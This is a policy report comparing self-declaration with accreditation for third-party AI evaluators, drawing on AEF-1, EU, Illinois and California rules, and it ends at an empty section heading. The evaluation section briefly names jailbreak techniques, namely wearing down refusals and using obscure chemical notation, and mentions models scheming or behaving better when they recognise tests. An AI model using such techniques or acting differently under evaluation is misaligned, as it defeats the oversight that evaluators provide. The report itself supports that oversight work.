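# Self-declaration or accreditation for third-party AI evaluators

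## Who evaluates AI systems, and what a trusted-vendor scheme would vouch for

A third-party evaluator is an organisation, separate from the developer of an AI system, that tests the system or audits the developer's safety practices. Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models bring in such evaluators, often shortly before a release, to find out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or whether it behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The field is young and has no agreed qualifications. One proposed remedy is a trusted-vendor scheme, in which a government or other body would publish a list of evaluators that it presents as suitable to hire. The dispute is over whether an evaluator could join the list by declaring that it follows published guidance, or would first have to pass an outside check. No AI safety institute (a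 government body that researches and tests advanced AI, such as the UK's AI Security Institute) appears to run such a list, so the scheme is a policy option for now, and evidence about it has to come from similar schemes.

### What evaluators do, and who relies on them

Researchers typically give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Capability tests measure what a model can do. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, has developed tasks that measure how much AI research a model can do on its own, and SecureBio, another non-profit, tests what models can do in biology. In adversarial testing, evaluators try to get past a model's safeguards, for instance by wearing down its refusals over a long conversation or by writing a chemical compound in a notation the safeguards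 may not recognise. Apollo Research specialises in detecting scheming, where a model pursues a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate.

An auditor can assess company practice without any testing, by reading records to check whether the developer followed its own safety policy. Commercial firms have started to enter the field. Under a partnership that Anthropic announced in September 2026, the consultancy Accenture will place evaluators inside Anthropic with access close to an employee's.

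*Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, sorts third-party testing by purpose: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. It does not cover wider audits or checks of legal compliance. In confirmation, the outside evaluator checks work the developer has already done, for example by re-running a test whose result fell just below a danger threshold, or by asking whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. For robustness, the evaluator investigates the same question with its own methods. In supplementation, it provides expertise the developer lacks in-house. These jobs require different skills, and a firm that reviews documents well may not know how to elicit a concealed capability from a model. Listing a firm as "trusted" would therefore tell a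 buyer little unless the list also stated a scope, meaning the specific kinds of test or audit for which the firm is suitable.

The developer usually chooses the evaluator, controls its access to the model and, in commercial work, also pays for the evaluation. Some non-profits refuse payment. METR takes none from AI companies, but it accepts free computing power and has disclosed that this and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. The developer uses the results to decide whether to release the model. Governments, customers and the public also rely on them, though they mostly had no say in who did the testing.

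None of these people can easily tell whether an evaluator's work was good. If an evaluator reports finding no dangerous capability, the model may have none, or the evaluator may have failed to draw it out. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls the second case a false negative, and argues that evaluators are more prone to it when they get little access, information or time. Outsiders cannot tell the two cases apart, and may not be able to until someone misuses the model. Economists call such a service a credence good, meaning that buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it.

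The developer is better placed than most to judge an evaluator's work, since it has run its own tests and can spot crude errors. But it often hires an outsider because it lacks experts in the field, and it would like a clean result, so its satisfaction is weak evidence that the evaluation was good. Customers and governments have less information. They see a published summary, often with few details of method. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that transparency is "quite poor overall right now". Customers and governments also can't readily compare evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare, that outside methods "vary in quality and comprehensiveness", and that standards for qualifying or accrediting assessors are at an early stage. These admissions carry some weight because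 the Forum's members choose the evaluators.

A competent evaluator can produce real knowledge, but no choice of evaluator guarantees a reliable forecast of how a model will behave in use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to show that results mean much outside the settings tested. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and behave better during them. Mallen still sees fairly strong evidence from evaluations that current systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

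A trusted-vendor list would vouch for an evaluator, but a sound evaluator can still deliver a limited evaluation. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, then got only four days. It disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the minimum conditions of an outside evaluation, which states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. The episode doesn't count against SecureBio's competence or candour, but a buyer who saw only its name on an approved list would not have known how short the testing was. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK institute also had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

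### The ladder of schemes

Self-declaration and accreditation are two of several levels of assurance. The table describes each level in its simplest form, as it would apply to AI evaluators.

| Scheme | What someone checks | Who checks, and when | What happens to an evaluator that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified declaration | Nothing beyond the evaluator's own statement that it meets the guidance | Nobody in advance; a client, rival or journalist may challenge the statement later | Usually nothing, unless someone exposes the statement as false and the list's publisher strikes the name |
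| Registration | At most, that the evaluator has filed the required information | The registrar, on entry and at renewal | The registrar rejects an incomplete filing or lets the entry lapse; poor work need not affect it |
| Declaration with spot checks | A sample of evaluators, or of their past work, against what they declared | The scheme's staff or a contractor, after entry | The scheme orders a correction or removes the evaluator, if the sample happens to catch it |
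| Accreditation | Competence, methods and independence, for a stated scope | An accrediting body, before entry and at intervals afterwards | The body refuses, narrows, suspends or withdraws the accreditation; the evaluator may still sell its services |
| Licensing | Whatever the law lays down | A regulator, before the evaluator does any work | The evaluator may not do the work at all |

The first four rungs describe how closely someone examines the evaluator, while the top rung, licensing, describes what the law does to evaluators who lack approval. A legislature could, in principle, license any evaluator that submits a form and pays a fee, which would be a stricter regime than voluntary accreditation but a much weaker check. Accreditation can also become something like licensing without any change in the law, if every large buyer refuses to hire an unaccredited firm.

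AEF-1 is close to self-declaration, since evaluators adopt it voluntarily and answer its questions about themselves. The SecureBio disclosure shows that an unverified statement can still be informative when it includes details the developer could contradict (four days, against a norm of twenty), which a claim like "We follow best practice" does not. California's registry of AI auditors is a step closer to accreditation, and the state's SB 813, under which the state designates auditors with demonstrated expertise as independent verification organisations, is closer still.

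Real schemes often mix self-assessment with outside review. *Ofcom Tech Accreditation Landscape* (2023), a study by the consultancy PUBLIC for the UK communications regulator, describes several. Under Cyber Essentials, a British scheme for basic computer security, an organisation assesses itself and an outside assessor approves the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds technical auditing and an on-site assessment by a licensed certification body. For digital health products in the National Health Service, the supplier fills in a questionnaire and the local health provider that wants to buy the product checks it. This makes the party with the most reason to care responsible for checking, but it works only where the buyer can judge the answers, and most buyers of AI evaluations cannot do so.

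PUBLIC found that, in general, outside accreditation gives high assurance but adapts slowly, while mixed schemes spread the effort and suit changing markets better. The finding is based on seven weeks of mostly desk research on eleven schemes, so it is little more than a sensible starting hypothesis.

### Accreditation and certification

People use "certification" and "accreditation" interchangeably, but the difference matters here. When a company wants to show that its management of information security meets an international standard, a certification body audits the company and issues a certificate. Accreditation is the check on whether the certification body is competent to do this, which in Britain is the job of UKAS, the national accreditation body.

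To certify an AI model would be to state that it meets a safety standard, while to accredit an evaluator such as SecureBio would be to state that it is competent to test models for biological risk. A trusted-vendor scheme makes statements only about evaluators' competence, so a developer that hired a listed evaluator could not properly claim that the scheme had approved its model. Official usage can differ. Britain's Online Safety Act lets Ofcom require some services to use "accredited technology", meaning products that meet minimum standards of accuracy in detecting certain illegal content. This report would call those products certified.

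### What current rules require of an evaluator

Three recent instruments give outside evaluators a formal role. Each has to describe, somehow, who may fill it.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI came first. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission published it on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. In a statement accompanying the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it. Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models, according to the entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The requirement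 does not apply if the model is "similarly safe" to another already shown to comply, or if the developer is unable to appoint an "appropriately qualified evaluator".

The second exception gives the developer considerable discretion, because the developer runs the search and first judges who is qualified. A developer with very high standards for evaluators could find none and be excused. An official list would make that harder to claim, because the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, could point to the names on it. In a position statement on the Code, interface, a think tank, proposed a similar approach, with assessment by default, an exemption only after a four-week search had found nobody qualified, and a "clear accreditation scheme" overseen by the AI Office. The Code's wording on access has a similar gap. It calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators, and Charnock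 and colleagues complain that it does not specify what this means in practice.

Illinois has gone further by requiring audits by law. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law firm Skadden's briefing *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to mandate independent audits of frontier developers. The annual requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and applies to developers with annual revenues above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor "shall possess demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience of "employing or contracting with individuals who possess technical expertise" in frontier model safety. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

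The audit provision names no body that approves auditors, so the developer initially decides whether an auditor has demonstrated competence. The only concrete element of competence is having worked with experts, which a general audit firm could satisfy by hiring a few contractors. Financial auditing has generally accepted standards, but the Frontier Model Forum wrote that prescribed standards for third-party assessment of frontier models do not yet exist.

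The Illinois General Assembly was more exact about money. Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. But the Act's definitions do not cover "financial interest", and someone will eventually have to define it to settle cases like that of Accenture, which also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its tools by other companies. Most of the Act's other safeguards come after the audit. The report must list the people involved, their conflicts of interest and the methods they used, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. These disclosures might well expose a poor auditor, but only after its audit was finished.

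The Illinois audit duty also covers only compliance with the Act's requirements on safety frameworks and reporting. The auditor need not test a model, so the duty is consistent with NPR's report, from autumn 2026, that no law yet mandates third-party evaluations.

The most recent wording is also the loosest. It comes from the White House accord, a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026, as Mascellino (2026) reported the next day in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the commitment that each company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection "are operating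 as intended". That clause specifies that the auditor or evaluator be independent and external, but does not mention competence. It also treats auditors and evaluators as interchangeable, though a firm that inspects controls and a laboratory that tries to defeat them would probably find different things. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will work out standards among themselves at regular meetings.

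All three instruments create demand for qualified outsiders but let the developer decide, at least at first, who qualifies. Governments elsewhere cannot fill the gap with their own testing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Outside the EU, it found none that places a binding evaluation duty on model developers, and almost every public evaluation body in the sample lacked the power to act on its findings. Such governments will often depend on evaluations by evaluators that someone else chose and commissioned.

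### Three tests for a scheme

The rest of the argument turns on how a scheme performs in three respects.

Reliability of the signal is the first: how much more confident a buyer should be in an evaluator after seeing its name on the list. Suppose, crudely, that evaluators are either competent or not. Let $g$ be the competent share of applicants, $a$ the chance that the scheme admits a competent one and $b$ the chance that it admits an incompetent one. The competent share of the list is then

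$$\frac{ga}{ga+(1-g)b}$$

If everyone who signs a declaration gets in, $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and the formula reduces to $g$. The list is then only as good as the pool of applicants, so the buyer learns nothing from it. With invented figures, if 60% of applicants are competent and an outside check admits 90% of those and 20% of the rest, about 87% of the list is competent. Two things could change this comparison. A penalty for false declarations might deter some bad applicants, which would raise $g$ before any check. And if an accreditor cannot tell good evaluators from bad, $a$ and $b$ will be close together, and its list will be more expensive but hardly better than the pool.

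Competition between evaluators covers how many suitable firms a developer can choose from, how easily new firms can enter, and what the firms compete on. The public is better served by three evaluators competing to be the most thorough than by ten competing to be the most accommodating. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, so a check that keeps out even a handful of good ones (the competent applicants lost when $a$ falls below 1) could matter a great deal.

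The third test is how much the scheme costs the people who ultimately pay for it. Evaluators build application fees, paperwork and waiting time into their prices. Developers pay those prices and may pass them on to their customers. When a non-profit does the evaluation, its donors cover the cost, and taxpayers pay for any part of the scheme the government funds. A fair comparison also has to count the harm from bad evaluations that a cheaper scheme lets through, which may fall on people who never bought anything from the developer.

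## The case for letting evaluators declare that they follow guidance

### How a soft scheme would run

A non-profit with six staff might test whether AI models can break into computer networks. Under self-declaration, a government body would first publish guidance for such work, covering what access to ask for, which conflicts of interest to disclose and how to report results. A director would then sign a statement that the non-profit follows the guidance. The body would check that the form was complete and add the non-profit to its public list, perhaps within days. If someone later complained that the non-profit had hidden a payment from a developer, the body would ask for an explanation, and would remove it from the list if the complaint proved true.

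No one examines at any stage whether the non-profit is good at its job. The scheme depends on the wording of the promise and on somebody complaining when an evaluator breaks it.

Some of the guidance already exists. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guidance for third-party evaluators. Nine countries and the European Union set up the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and it has the standing to ask evaluators to sign. But the document leaves out red-teaming (adversarial testing) and evaluations of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. The imaginary non-profit mostly does those two things, so it could sign in good faith while promising very little about its main work.

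### Why start with a promise

The best argument for starting with self-declaration is speed. An accreditor can't admit anyone until it has agreed criteria and people qualified to apply them, and AI evaluation is short of both. Evaluators can declare that they follow guidance as soon as it is written. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, was in use within a year of its first version, which *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) dates to 4 December 2025. By autumn 2026, NPR had reported that several evaluators had adopted it, and SecureBio had used it to disclose how little time it got with OpenAI's Astra.

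Declarations also take up less of an evaluator's time. A small team can write one in a few days, whereas preparing for an outside assessment takes people away from testing. A large consultancy would hardly notice their absence, but a six-person specialist firm might decide not to apply. Buyers would then find the consultancy on the list of accredited evaluators but not the specialist.

Defenders of self-declaration can also argue that evaluation methods are too immature for accreditation. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that accuracy falls as systems become more complex. An accreditor that approved a fixed set of methods now would approve some bad ones, and evaluators would keep using them to keep their accreditation. An evaluator that has only declared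 its practice can change it and announce the change. This argument is weaker than it first looks, because an accreditor could examine how an evaluator validates its methods without prescribing any, and the guidance behind a declaration can also become outdated.

The last argument is that a declaration can be enforced, which makes it more than a formality. An evaluator that quietly lets a developer edit its report has behaved badly by most people's standards, but it may not have broken any commitment. If it has signed a public statement that it controls its own reports, then it has broken one. A client or a regulator can compare its conduct with the statement, and an evaluator on a government list could lose its place. The statement has to be worded precisely, because nobody can prove that a firm failed to "follow best practice".

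### AEF-1 and the September letter

AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, mostly sets out operating conditions. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published a statement, under five headings, of how it meets those conditions. The table lists one or two promises from each heading and who would be able to notice a breach.

| Heading | What SecureBio promises | Who could notice a breach |
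|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | To request versions of the model without safety filters, and to state publicly if its access was insufficient | The developer, which receives the request |
| Conflicts of interest | Never to take funding that depends on the results, and to disclose funding in every public report | The developer and SecureBio's staff; outsiders only if the payment leaves a public trace |
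| Analytic autonomy | To keep control of methods, and of the analysis and wording in its public reports | The developer and SecureBio's staff |
| Transparent methods and results | To state which tests it ran, with which tools and settings | Any careful reader can spot an omission; checking accuracy means running the tests again |
| Sensitive information | To give developers no power to redact unfavourable findings | The developer and SecureBio's staff |

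The developer appears in four of the five rows. But several of these promises exist to protect the public from the developer's influence, so the developer would usually have wanted a breach or at least agreed to it.

None of the five headings is a test of skill. SecureBio comes closer to one with promises that go beyond AEF-1. It says it keeps some test questions private and compares a model's scores on those with its scores on the rest, since a large gap could mean that the model had seen the other questions in training. It also says it plants "canary strings" in its tests, which are distinctive bits of text that make leaked copies easy to find. These are sensible precautions, and describing them shows that an evaluator knows test questions can leak, but readers still have to trust that SecureBio carries them out.

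Adopting AEF-1 cannot mean meeting every norm in it. The standard's figure is at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, but Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. An adopter can still promise to publish the shortfall, which is useful to a buyer. The shortfall also counters the suspicion that evaluators wrote themselves a standard they would always pass, since they would have picked a smaller number if they had wanted that.

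In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators. Among them were the head of the UN's scientific panel on AI and a whistleblower who had worked at OpenAI, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The letter urges the leading AI companies to rely on evaluators that keep full editorial control and meaningfully disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. It also suggests that companies give several evaluation groups the same access as company safety staff.

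The letter offers some support for self-declaration. Evaluators could already commit to editorial control and disclosure of conflicts in a signed statement, without an accrediting body. But only developers can grant the access the letter requests. An evaluator can declare that it will ask for employee-level access, or refuse work without it, but a list of evaluators does not bind the companies that hold the models. The letter is therefore better evidence of agreement about how evaluators should behave than about how they should be admitted to a list.

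### What California's registry asks for

California has gone furthest in turning such a list into law. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, together with SB 813, CIO Dive reported. AB 1405 had stalled a year earlier, when a committee held it on 29 August 2025, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. Legislators then changed it substantially, so descriptions from 2025 can mislead. The account below follows the enacted version, Chapter 178 of the Statutes of 2026, as reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

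The law applies to "covered AI audits", which are audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs in order to comply with state law. A voluntary test of how well a model answers questions about pathogens would probably fall outside it. The state's Government Operations Agency must open the registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. This is legally a licensing requirement, though the paperwork is much closer to that of ordinary registration.

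An auditor files its name and contact details, the California laws under which it audits, any certifications or accreditations it holds, and a description of its services in no more than 500 words. It must also supply a standard operating procedure, the only item with technical content. The procedure must refer to any standards the auditor applies and describe the basis for any claims the auditor makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods. Read literally, this requires little of an auditor that applies no standards and makes no such claims. The auditor may black out trade secrets, and it has 90 days to report a material change.

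The conduct rules are more demanding. A registered auditor may not audit a company if it has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though reasonable pay for the audit does not count by itself. It may not audit its own work. It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Its team must together have the knowledge and skills to do the job competently, and must follow "widely recognized industry standards", but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Few are available for frontier models, so this last duty currently requires little.

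One rule became weaker in the legislature. An earlier version would have stopped an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted rule bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could start negotiating for one as soon as their work on it ends.

The law treats licensed accountants as meeting the independence and competence standards if they follow their own profession's rules, including the code of conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. That code also requires professional competence, but the profession developed it for accountants, and it is an open question how well it transfers to auditing the controls around a frontier model.

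The closest thing to a self-declaration comes after registration. With every covered audit, the auditor must give the audited company a report that includes a signed and dated statement that the audit complied with the law. The report must also describe the audit's limitations, including material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. This resembles AEF-1's requirement that evaluators disclose shortfalls, but it is backed by a legal penalty. The weakness is that the report goes to the company and the chapter doesn't require its publication, whereas the Illinois law requires the developer to release a redacted copy.

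The state itself checks very little. The chapter sets no entry test and provides for no spot checks of past work. The agency must offer an online form for anyone to report misconduct, and auditors may not stop their employees from using it or punish those who do. The agency "may investigate" a report but does not have to. A violation is grounds for removal from the registry and for referral to the Attorney General, but before removing anyone, the agency must give written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing broke the rules, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which must investigate.

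The agency may write regulations and adopt further professional standards, so a future administration could make the regime stricter without a new law. In its present form, AB 1405 is not a trusted-vendor scheme. The agency must state prominently on the registry's website that registration is not a recommendation or endorsement by the state. But registered auditors must display their registration number on all advertising for covered audits, and they don't have to include the disclaimer. Many buyers will see a state-issued number in a brochure and never visit the page with the disclaimer.

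### Would a bare registry breed distrust?

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an analysis of the bill for a hearing on 1 April 2025, described third-party audits as meant to increase trust in AI systems. An objection associated with the California Chamber of Commerce is that a registry without standards would create distrust instead. The reasoning is presumably that if the state lists everyone who files a form, weak auditors will appear beside strong ones. When a weak auditor misses something serious, the public will blame the registry, and good auditors will suffer because they are listed there too. Companies that paid for careful audits will then find their reports trusted no more than cheap ones.

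The phrase "without standards" is only partly accurate. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) described even the April 2025 version as setting "certain minimum standards" for AI auditing. The enacted version has detailed rules on conflicts of interest and on what a report must contain, but no technical standard for judging the quality of an audit. The objection is valid on that point, and it applies equally to any list that admits evaluators based on their own declarations.

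Supporters of the law present the registry as one part of a larger system. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor, wrote to the bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, in June that AB 1405 and SB 813 were "complementary measures". SB 813 provides for designating auditors with demonstrated expertise, which AB 1405 does not. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that the framework was a useful first step because businesses would learn which auditors they could turn to. She accepted that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations. OpenAI called the laws a step in the right direction, although it would prefer the federal government to require independent assessments.

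This is a reasonable answer about timing, since a state can hardly set standards for auditors it doesn't know about. It does less to address the worry about distrust, because a buyer in a hurry will see little difference between a directory and a mark of quality, and the registration number in the advertising makes confusion more likely. The reply also weakens part of the case for declarations. If the registry needs SB 813 beside it to be trustworthy, its supporters are still relying on an outside judgment of expertise.

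The registry also takes time and money. If the agency uses all the time it has, the registry will open almost four years after the bill was introduced in February 2025. The agency estimated that the July 2025 version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The claim that soft schemes start fast holds for AEF-1, which needed no legislation, but is much less true of a soft scheme that a legislature has to pass.

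### When a false declaration pays

Firms in other trades have claimed approvals that they did not deserve, so a declared scheme has to make lying a bad bet. Let $G$ be what an evaluator gains from a false declaration, $L$ what it loses on detection, and $p$ the chance of detection. The scheme deters the lie only if

$$pL > G, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{G}{L}$$

Suppose that a place on the list earns an evaluator £200,000 in extra profit ($G$), and that exposure would cost it £1 million in lost contracts and penalties ($L$). The chance of detection then has to exceed 20% for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. This assumes that the evaluator keeps the £200,000 even if it is caught. If it also had to repay that money, the threshold would fall to $G/(G+L)$, or about 17%.

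The figures are invented, but the condition helps show which schemes would fail. Giving evaluators a chance to put things right, as AB 1405 does, lowers the expected loss. If half of the evaluators caught can correct their filing without loss, the average loss drops to £500,000 and the required rate of detection doubles to 40%. $L$ also depends on who is lying. An evaluator with a long record of published work has a reputation to protect, so the threat of removal is strongest against the evaluators that buyers already had least reason to doubt. A firm that opened last month may have only £150,000 to lose, including its expected earnings. For that firm $G$ is larger than $L$, and even certain detection would not deter it.

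Requiring a declaration has no effect on an evaluator that sincerely overrates itself, because the evaluator would believe the declaration it signed. In a field this young, such mistakes may well be more common than deliberate false claims.

Detection also requires someone to notice the breach, someone to report it, and the scheme's staff to act on the report. If each of these happens half the time, the overall chance is 12.5%, well below the 20% in the example.

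Developers are best placed to notice when an evaluator departs from the guidance it says it follows, but a developer that got the lenient report it wanted has no reason to complain. Developers might instead report evaluators that were careless with confidential material or whose findings they disliked, which would bias the complaints towards the wrong targets. The evaluator's own staff know nearly as much, and California's ban on retaliation is meant to protect them, but in a team of six everyone would guess who had complained.

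Rival evaluators have the expertise and a commercial motive to challenge a competitor's declaration, but they usually lack the evidence. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank in Washington, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share the results of their work so that others can judge its quality. That would help a good deal, but rivals also have reasons to stay silent. Bauer-Kahan described what she hears from evaluators about the companies they test: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Such an evaluator may not want to accuse a competitor of going easy on a company that both hope to work for.

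When Accenture and Anthropic announced their evaluation partnership, NPR noted that neither company's press release addressed the conflict of interest that their other business relationship might create. Reporters can find that kind of problem because commercial partnerships leave public evidence. They are much less likely to discover that an evaluator gave up too early when trying to get a model to show a dangerous capability.

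The remaining check is the body that runs the list. In California, it may investigate after a report, but the law sets up no programme for it to investigate on its own initiative. A self-declaration scheme could raise the odds of catching false declarations at little expense by requiring listed evaluators to publish certain facts: their conflicts of interest, the days and access they got, the tests they ran and, where safe, the results. Rivals and reporters could then catch broken promises about money, time and disclosure often enough to make many lies unprofitable. To catch poor testing, someone with the right skills would still have to repeat some of the work, and a complaints process provides no funding for that.

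## The case for accreditation after an outside check

A complaints process relies on volunteers to notice bad testing. Under accreditation, a skilled assessor examines an evaluator's work before the evaluator is listed, and again later. The case for accreditation is largely that it catches evaluators that are honest but not very good at testing.

### From application to withdrawal

Suppose the imaginary six-person non-profit applies for accreditation. Accreditors in established trades mostly follow a similar sequence of steps, and an accreditor of AI evaluators could use it too.

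The non-profit first applies for a scope, the set of tests it wants to be accredited to run. It might include tests of whether AI agents can find and exploit software flaws, and leave out tests for deception, which it has tried only twice. A self-declaration can also state a scope, but nobody asks for proof. An accreditation assessor asks for examples of past work in each area the applicant claims, so limited experience soon becomes obvious.

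Next, the assessor reads the paperwork, including written methods, contracts, accounts and some old reports with their raw logs. The contracts help the assessor check independence, because they show whether a developer has a right to edit the evaluator's reports. The logs are better evidence of competence. If the team reported that a model could not break into a test network, the logs show whether the model made three attempts or three hundred.

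The assessor then interviews the people who do the testing, who may know things that the director who signed the form does not. The assessor can ask a tester why she gave the model one set of tools and not another, and what result would have persuaded her to continue testing. Interviews may also reveal that the well-known expert listed on the non-profit's website works there only two days a month.

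After the interviews, the assessor watches the team work. The written method may require testers to check by hand every run that the scoring software marks as a failure, but near a deadline they may check only one in twenty. An assessor who relied on documents and interviews could easily miss that. Observation is awkward because a developer may not want an outsider present during tests of an unreleased model. The accreditor could instead watch the team test a publicly available model, or set a proficiency test to which it already knows the right answer. Even then, people tend to work more carefully when they know someone is watching.

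The accreditor then decides, preferably through someone who took no part in the assessment and so is less likely to be swayed by familiarity with the evaluator's staff. It can approve all or part of the scope, ask for corrections, or refuse. A body that accepts self-declarations has no comparable grounds for refusing a complete and plausible form.

After approving an evaluator, the assessor returns at intervals to repeat some of the checks, a process called surveillance. A team of six can lose most of its expertise when two people resign, and its old self-declaration would remain on its website unchanged. In the invented list from earlier, about 87% of the evaluators were competent. If a fifth of the competent ones stopped being competent each year and there were no new checks, that figure would fall to about 70% after one year and 45% after three.

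If a serious complaint arrives, the accreditor already has the evaluator's methods on file and can compare them with what happened, while a registry that only lists evaluators would have to begin with almost no information. The accreditor can suspend the evaluator for one kind of work while it investigates, and withdraw the accreditation if the problem proves serious.

CREST, a non-profit that accredits cybersecurity firms, has launched an accreditation for firms that test the security of systems built on generative AI, as Tarre (2026) reported in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*. Assessors look at staff competence, methods, tools, quality controls and the evidence behind a firm's conclusions. Applicants must also hold CREST's accreditation for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems) or apply for both together. CREST's chief executive,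 Nick Benson, said that offering such a service and being able to deliver it effectively "are two different things". The scheme launched in August 2026, so it is too early to know whether accredited firms do better work than others.

### When readers cannot check the auditor

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed argument for accrediting AI auditors. It argues that many facts about a frontier developer's safety and security are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret, so the public could not judge a developer from published material alone. It proposes giving private auditors deep, secure access to non-public information so they can verify developers' claims and publish conclusions for others to rely on. The audits would cover the whole company, including its internal use of AI systems and its protections against theft.

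Rivals and reporters can catch some poor work from published results, but an auditor that has read a developer's training records can't publish them. The deeper an auditor's access, the less of its reasoning outsiders can check, and the more they have to trust it. Accreditation would give them a reason to trust the auditor if someone who had seen its confidential work examined it first. Brundage and colleagues say that outsiders are right to doubt developers "checking their own homework", given how that approach has turned out in other industries. Outsiders have the same reason to doubt an evaluator that vouches for its own competence.

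The paper's Recommendation 3 calls for an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors with "tiered certifications and specialty endorsements, as well as meaningful accountability mechanisms". The tiers could follow the four levels of assurance the paper proposes for audits. The first level matches the best current practice. At the second, auditors get more non-public information and rely less on what the company tells them. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, but at the fourth an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. An accreditor might then approve a firm for first-level audits but not for second-level ones, which would give buyers more information than a simple yes or no.

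With specialty endorsements, an accreditor could recognise SecureBio's competence in biology without implying that it can also test a model's hacking skills. Brundage and colleagues expect some auditors to lack the full range of expertise and need subcontractors or partners. Endorsements would help these auditors find suitable ones.

Accountability means an auditor can lose its status. The paper separately proposes an oversight body with the power to revoke accreditation. It also proposes legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided the auditor follows established best practices. An auditor caught ignoring those practices could then lose legal protection as well as contracts.

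The paper lists accreditation among the ways to increase the number of audit providers, which is surprising because accreditation keeps some applicants out. Presumably it would also attract firms that now have no way to prove themselves. The paper offers a plan and comparisons with other industries, but no trial comparing accredited and unaccredited AI auditors. Some of its authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which might apply for accreditation. Another author, Anka Reuel, is sceptical of current evaluation methods. The paper states that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim, but her participation suggests that such sceptics can still take accreditation seriously.

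Some developers also want evaluators to be qualified. In June 2026, Anthropic published a proposed framework that would require developers of advanced AI to engage at least one "qualified independent evaluator", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of that bill. The framework describes independence as having no financial interest in the developer and no major conflicts of interest. Competence is harder to define briefly, and if the law leaves it undefined, the developer will judge it first, as in Illinois.

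### Singapore accredits its first five firms

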